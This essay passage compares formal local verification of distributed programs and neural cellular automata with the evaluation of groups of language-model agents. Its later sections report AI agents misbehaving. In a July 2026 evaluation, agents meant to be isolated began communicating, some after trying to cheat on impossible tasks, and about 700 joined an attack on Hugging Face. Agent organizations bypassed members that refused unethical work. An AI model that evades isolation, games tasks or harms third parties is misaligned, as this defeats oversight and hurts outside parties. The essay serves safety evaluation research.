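All promises hold at step 0. If they all hold at step $t$, the implication shows that they all hold at step $t+1$. By induction, they hold at every step, in a ring of any size. Neighbours' promises depend on each other, but the argument is not circular because each promise depends only on promises from earlier steps.

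Without that delay, the argument can fail. Suppose two members are each guaranteed to output 1 whenever the other outputs 1 at the same moment. Both guarantees hold even if both members output 0, so they don't prove that either member outputs 1.

Promises about what will eventually happen have the same weakness. Each left-first philosopher can truthfully promise, "If my right-hand neighbour frees our chopstick for long enough, I will eat and then put mine down." When they are all stuck, every promise is still true because its condition is never met, so checking the philosophers one by one would not reveal the problem.

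One way to break the circle is to number the chopsticks and have each philosopher take the lower-numbered one first. Whoever holds the highest-numbered chopstick in use either has both chopsticks already or needs a higher-numbered one, which must be free, so somebody can always proceed. The numbering ends the chain of assumptions, but it also makes the philosophers different, because one now reaches first for the opposite side from everyone else.

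*Complete Local Reasoning About Parameterized Programs Over Topologies* (Cheng and Farzan, 2026) automates a broad form of local proof. The method looks for an invariant, which is a property that holds for every choice of $k$ members and that every update keeps true. To check it, a program has to consider groups of $k+1$ members, made up of the $k$ in the property and one more that acts.

The statement "no two members hold the token" illustrates this with $k = 2$. Suppose member $w$ passes the token to $u$, and we want to know whether some other member $v$ could also hold one. Before the pass, $w$ had the token, so by the invariant $v$ didn't, and the pass doesn't affect $v$. This argument uses three members and works in a group of any size. In a more complicated network, the program has to repeat this check for every way the $k+1$ members can be connected or separated.

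Cheng and Farzan tried their tool, Mosaic, on 30 programs whose processes are arranged in rings, lines, grids and trees, and it proved 26 of them correct for every size. In one example, each process in a line receives a number, adds or subtracts 1 and passes it on, while two counters record how often each happens. The tool searches for a proof that the final number equals the first plus the number of additions minus the number of subtractions. The processes handle whole numbers of any size, so a model checker couldn't list the states even for a short line.

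In the four failures, one tree program needed arithmetic that the solver couldn't handle, one grid program produced too large a problem, and the solver failed on one line program and one ring program. Grids need especially heavy computation because a cell's four neighbours play different roles. Invariants about pairs of grid members required checks on 347 small programs even after optimization. Some other programs have no invariant of this form. For instance, Rule 90 produces an even number of live cells, but this is a fact about the whole ring, so no property of a fixed number of cells can express it unless the cells carry extra information, such as a running count.

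### From programs to trained cells

There seems to be no published formal verification of a trained NCA. The nearest work is about the Game of Life. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) describes proofs about circuits built from Life patterns, including a circuit that runs Life inside Life. An interactive theorem prover, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, checked the whole argument of about 9,500 lines. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously verified constructions in a cellular automaton this way. Their proofs are about starting patterns that people designed, whereas verifying an NCA would require proofs about patterns that training produced.

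Some questions about the growing NCA have a simple cutoff, because growth from a seed spreads by at most one cell per step. After 96 steps the pattern fits in a square of 193×193 cells. Any larger grid with the same random masks produces the same picture up to then, so a proof for that one grid would cover all the larger ones too. But the proof would have to cover every possible set of masks. A lizard of about 500 living cells involves up to 48,000 random choices in 96 steps, which give far too many combinations to list. The cutoff also grows with the length of the run, so a proof of this kind can't show that the lizard lasts forever.

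A guarantee for all times could come from a certificate, a quantity that a local check proves to be shrinking. Let $e_i(t)$ measure how far member $i$ is from its target state. Suppose we can prove for the shared rule that

$$e_i(t+1) \le a\,e_i(t) + b\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j(t),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers. If every member has $d$ neighbours and $E(t)$ is the largest deviation in the group, then

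$$E(t+1) \le (a+bd)\,E(t).$$

When $a + bd$ is less than 1, the whole group approaches its target, however many members it has. With $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.1$ and $d = 3$ neighbours each, the largest deviation shrinks by at least 10% per step and falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. Both the members and the function that measures $e_i$ can be trained networks, as long as the inequality is proved for every relevant state, not just a sample.

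For a growing NCA, proving the inequality would be difficult but might be possible. Once we know which of the 128 first-layer units output zero, the cell's update is a linear function of the 144 numbers in its block, and a solver can check linear inequalities exactly. But in the worst case the solver would have to consider 2^128 combinations of units, and the alive test adds more cases.

The inequality also can't hold for every state, since an empty grid never becomes a lizard. A certificate could apply only within some region around the lizard, and the proof would have to show that runs starting there never leave it. Kvalsund and Stovold's automata ended in small oscillations, so the target would have to be a small set of states instead of a single one.

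The five-gate checkerboard circuit is a better first candidate. Each of its cells has eight bits, which suits tools built for finite-state programs. Whether a checkerboard appears on every grid from every start is also a typical question for parameterized verification.

### Connections, neighbours and timing

Even a complete proof about a member usually depends on how the members are connected. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, the certificate works for three neighbours, but with five the factor becomes 1.1 and the certificate guarantees nothing. Similarly, *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that Lehmann and Rabin's randomized rules can fail when the philosophers are connected in an arbitrary network instead of a ring, and proposes a different rule in which philosophers assign random priorities. Anyone who reuses a verified member in a new network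 therefore has to check the network too.

The assumptions about neighbours also need checking, especially if they aren't part of the shared rule. Emerson and Namjoshi's cutoffs require every member to pass the token on eventually. One broken member that keeps it can make all the others wait forever, even though they still run the program that passed the check. Similarly, an NCA's certificate holds only if the neighbours are in the permitted region, and a large wound may put them outside it.

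Researchers have designed many algorithms for small robot swarms that move around a ring of any length, but their hand-written proofs have often contained errors. A general method can decide whether such an algorithm always avoids unsafe arrangements if the robots all act in step, but no such method exists if they act at different times.

With timing assumptions, "eventually" can also be replaced by a probability of eating within a given time. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* reports a result by Lynch, Saias and Segala, who assumed that a philosopher trying to eat never waits more than one time unit for a turn. Whenever someone is trying to eat, the chance that someone starts eating within 13 time units is then at least 1 in 8. If nobody does, the same bound applies to the next 13, so the chance that nobody has eaten after 35 such periods (455 time units) is at most (7/8)^35, or less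 than 1%.

An NCA's random mask sets no fixed limit on how long a cell can go without updating. If some cells skip an update, the certificate guarantees that the largest deviation has shrunk only once every cell has updated. At an update rate of 0.5, the chance that a given cell misses 20 particular updates in a row is about one in a million. But in a lizard with 500 living cells, at least one cell will miss 20 in a row in roughly a fifth of all 1,000-step runs. A proof that assumes every cell updates at least once in any 20 steps would not apply to those runs, so a guarantee for a masked NCA has to include the probability that the timing assumption fails.

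## Groups of language-model agents compared with their members

A proof that covers a collective of any size needs an exact statement of the rule its members follow. Agents built on one large language model share a rule because they run the same weights, but nobody can state briefly how those weights respond to every possible text. Researchers therefore test the agents one at a time, then let them interact, and compare the results. Agents that share a model can still act differently because each has its own context, the text that describes its situation and history.

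### Twenty-four agents agree on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a naming game, in which pairs of agents try to say the same thing. At each step, a program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. An agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five games but doesn't mention a group, and agents are rewarded only for matching their current partner.

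The team ran the game with three versions of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1) and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. With each model, the whole group came to use a single letter. This happened within 15 rounds for three of the four models, where a round has as many games as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although the program shuffled the list for every agent in every game. The team checked whether single agents already favoured these letters by looking at the choices of agents with no record of earlier games. These choices sometimes predicted the group's choice. When the list was the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and the groups settled on A. But with the ten-letter list, which left out A, single Llama 2 and Claude agents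 showed no significant preference in their first choices, and their groups still favoured particular letters.

The clearest case had only two letters, Q and M. The team collected 5,000 first choices from one model and 10,000 from each of the other three, and no model's choices differed significantly from a 50–50 split. Yet groups of each model settled on one letter more often than the other.

### Where the bias was

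For Llama 3.1, the paper reports how an agent's choice depends on its record.

| Earlier games (own letter, partner's letter) | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Q, M | 95.1% |
| M, Q | 0.5% |
| Q, Q | 0.3% |
| M, M | 99.0% |
| Q, M, then M, Q | 54.9% |
| M, Q, then Q, M | 84.8% |

After one game, an agent nearly always repeats a letter that matched and drops one that didn't. The four possible records are about equally likely, and an agent's chance of choosing M, averaged over them, is 48.7%, so there is still little sign of a bias.

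The asymmetry appears after two games. The last two records in the table are identical except that Q and M are swapped, so an agent that treated the letters alike would choose M after one as often as it chose Q after the other. Llama 3.1 chose M 84.8% of the time after "M, Q, then Q, M", but chose Q only 45.1% of the time after "Q, M, then M, Q". The average chance of M over the eight most likely two-game records is 56.3%. Agents then see M more often in successful games, which makes them repeat it.

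Each agent had the bias that the paper describes as collective and absent in individuals. Giving a single agent the right two-game record would have revealed it, but the individual test covered only the empty record, which is like testing a Life cell in isolation. The result shows that verifying the parts in the weakest of the three senses, where each agent passes a test on its own, isn't enough to predict the group's behavior. It doesn't rule out that someone who knew how an agent responds to every record could predict it.

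### A rule table with 1,365 lines

That knowledge is within reach when there are only two words. A game then has four possible outcomes, so the number of records of up to five games is

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 = 1{,}365.$$

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues extracted the probability of each word for every record from four models. They then simulated groups of agents that chose words using a table of these probabilities, and the results closely matched those from groups that queried the models directly. A complete description of one member was therefore enough to predict the group by simulation, as it is for a cellular automaton.

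The table also made much larger groups affordable. For very large ones, the team replaced the individual agents with an equation. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with record $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i\,x_j \;-\; x_k,$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with record $i$ has record $k$ after playing an agent with record $j$. The sum adds the agents who arrive at record $k$, and the last term removes those whose records change. The equation doesn't follow any individual agent, but it predicts which word a large group will adopt.

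The team compared single agents with groups of 24 and found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse a preference. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

Above a certain size, a group that reaches agreement always adopts the same word, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For the pair "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent leaned toward "straight", while groups of six or more leaned toward "gay". Someone who tested only single agents and pairs would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups. For many properties of rings that pass a token, checking rings up to a small cutoff size is enough to prove the property for all larger rings, but nobody has proved such a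 cutoff for these agents.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

In another test, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that made the whole group switch.

The share of committed agents needed to switch a group from one letter to the other ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 group to 67%, a majority, in one Llama 2 group. More were needed when the group had started on the letter that groups tended to choose anyway. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. A well-known experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but these results give no reason to expect a single threshold for all language models.

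The thresholds also depend on how the models were tested. For most models, the team counted a switch only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time. Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five, and a shorter memory may make it easier to displace an old convention.

### When tests of one agent predict the group

Two studies from 2026 measured single agents in the situations they would face in a group. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent sees everyone else's current opinion and states its own. Let $m$ be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion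 nearly always followed the curve

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big[1 + \tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\big],$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority and $h$ its own leaning.

If $\beta$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.2, an agent facing an even split chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. Yet under the formula, a large group can stay at about 94% support for the second opinion, because each agent sees that majority and follows it. If $h$ is 0.3, no such state exists, and the group returns to the first opinion. The fitted values of $\beta$ and $h$ correctly distinguished the pairs where groups stayed with the less favoured opinion from those where they returned to the favoured one.

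The paper concludes that aligning individual agents does not guarantee an aligned group. Its data support a narrower claim, because it calls a group "misaligned" when the group holds the opinion its members would otherwise tend to reject, whether or not that opinion is harmful. The abstract also warns about small numbers of adversarial agents, but in the paper's main example of a permanent shift, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones.

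A curve measured at one group size may not hold at others. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that agents follow the majority less strongly as the group grows, until agreement becomes practically impossible.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) reports a similar problem on social networks. Its 1,000 agents, all running the small model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When it saw 20 of 100, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The fraction is the same in both cases, so a test that recorded only the fraction would miss the difference.

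The researchers queried single agents 200 times for each combination of $m$ sharing accounts out of $k$. An agent decides again whenever another account it follows shares the post, so the chance that it has shared by the time $m$ accounts have is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-f(j,k)\big),$$

where $f(j,k)$ is the measured chance of sharing at a single decision. If that chance is 10% after one account shares and 30% after the second, for example, the total is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 = 37\%$.

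These measurements predicted how far posts spread through whole networks, including how many initial sharers it took to start a large cascade. When the researchers averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions were often badly wrong, and no correction based on the network alone could fix them. The error was largest on networks where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, and for one post on a sparse network it went in the opposite direction.

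This is good evidence that tests of individual agents can predict how a group behaves, though the set-up made an accurate prediction nearly inevitable. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect their choices. Still, two posts spread slightly earlier in the full runs than predicted. Rare decisions might explain some of this, since a response with a probability of 0.5% has more than a one-in-three chance of never appearing in 200 queries.

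A single test can also predict much of what agents do later when shared history has little effect. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them divide points for ten rounds. The group label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism, and ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing. When agents had to forgo points themselves to give them to others, the label accounted for only about 2 points out of 10. The paper attributes much of the agents' behaviour to copying what they saw others do.

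In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had agents exchange arguments as well as votes. About 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Discussion made the groups more accurate on the mathematics but often moved their political opinions to the right. A compact model of social pressure predicted the outcomes for new questions and new kinds of network. The researchers fitted this model to changes of opinion recorded during group discussions. Its success therefore shows that the groups follow a fairly simple pattern, but not that tests of isolated agents would have revealed it.

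### One agent against an organization

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model working alone with the same model working as a team. The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote ten consultancy tasks, such as a request to raise a bank's profits, and based them on real enforcement actions by US agencies. Two further tasks involved writing software. The researchers scored each result for business value and for how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for its models.

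With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations of agents scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than single agents. The average gap in ethics was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human ratings of 74 proposals also showed a gap.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, agents working on a narrow part of a task lost track of the ethical limits on the whole task. Second, when an agent refused to take part, the other agents stopped emailing it and continued without it. In such an organization, a refusal that would end the task for an agent working alone only removes one contributor.

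The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary work, and they don't claim that every model shows it. The comparison changes the prompts as well as the number of agents, since a specialist in cost analysis receives a different prompt from an agent responsible for the whole proposal. Testing single agents with the specialists' prompts and emails would show how much of the gap such tests could predict.

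### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR also reports that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone.

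This single incident is enough to show that a limit measured on one agent may not hold for many, and that agents may not stay separate even if the evaluation assumes they will. If they interact, results from testing them separately no longer reflect the conditions in which they act.

But the incident doesn't show that the agents would have passed good individual tests. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had begun looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. Testing single agents on impossible tasks might have revealed that tendency, but not how 700 of them would act on it.

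We also can't tell from this incident how often similar ones happen. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, using several models, and the 700 that joined the attack weren't independent cases, because they were reading each other's messages. To measure the effect of communication, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same tasks in a secure environment, with and without a way to communicate.

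The evidence also has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, including into whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour.

### Do groups need their own evaluation?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of agents behave in ways their members do not. Later experiments give this considerable support. Agents whose first choices were balanced formed biased groups, a preference reversed when the group reached six members, and organizations of agents completed work that a single agent would have refused.

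Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that the tests of individual agents were too narrow. If evaluators test one agent in the situations it will meet in a group, they can calculate what the group will do, even on networks they have never run. This could take less work and apply more widely than testing groups directly, since a group test covers only the group sizes and networks that someone tried.

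The reply works only if the evaluators know which features of a situation matter and can cover them. Even for sharing a post, Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post. In the naming game, going from two words to ten raises the number of possible memories of up to five games from 1,365 to about 10 billion. Agents that exchange free text have far more possible contexts still. Baumann and Starnini also relied on full group runs to confirm that their measurements were sufficient, and they acknowledge that personas, memory and the content of messages would require further measurements.

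Evaluators therefore need to test some groups, if only to find out what their tests of individual agents miss. They can then extend the results to groups that are too large or too numerous to run by testing single agents in realistic contexts.

Another option is to make the members' rule readable. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked models to describe a strategy for a social dilemma and turn it into code. People can inspect the code before anyone uses it, and researchers can run hundreds of agents with little computation. But when agents copied the strategies that scored highest, larger groups ended up with mostly selfish strategies and poor results for everyone. Reading each program alone wouldn't show which ones would spread.

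### How far the comparison with automata goes

The naming game is close to a cellular automaton. Every agent applies the same rule to a small amount of local information, and agents differ only in their records. They have no fixed neighbours because they are paired at random, but the group's behaviour can still be predicted from a table of the agents' responses.

A model's parameters are a problem for the comparison only when the agent's inputs are too varied to list, because nobody can then derive the missing responses from the weights. Llama 3.1 has 70 billion parameters, more than eight million times as many as a lizard-growing NCA, but when the agent sees only five games with two words, 1,365 probabilities can replace them all.

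Long memory makes agents' inputs more varied. An NCA cell stores its past in 16 numbers, while an agent may keep a record of everything it has read and done. Two agents facing the same request can respond differently because of a message one of them received hours earlier, so testing an agent with a fresh context is a poor way to predict what either will do.

Deployed agents also work in open environments. A cell can't read beyond its neighbourhood because the program that runs the grid gives it no way to. In the July incident, the agents were meant to have no neighbours, but they found others anyway. A guarantee based on assumptions about neighbours would have failed there, even if everything it said about the individual agent had been correct. For such systems, someone also has to verify the barriers that determine which agents can interact.
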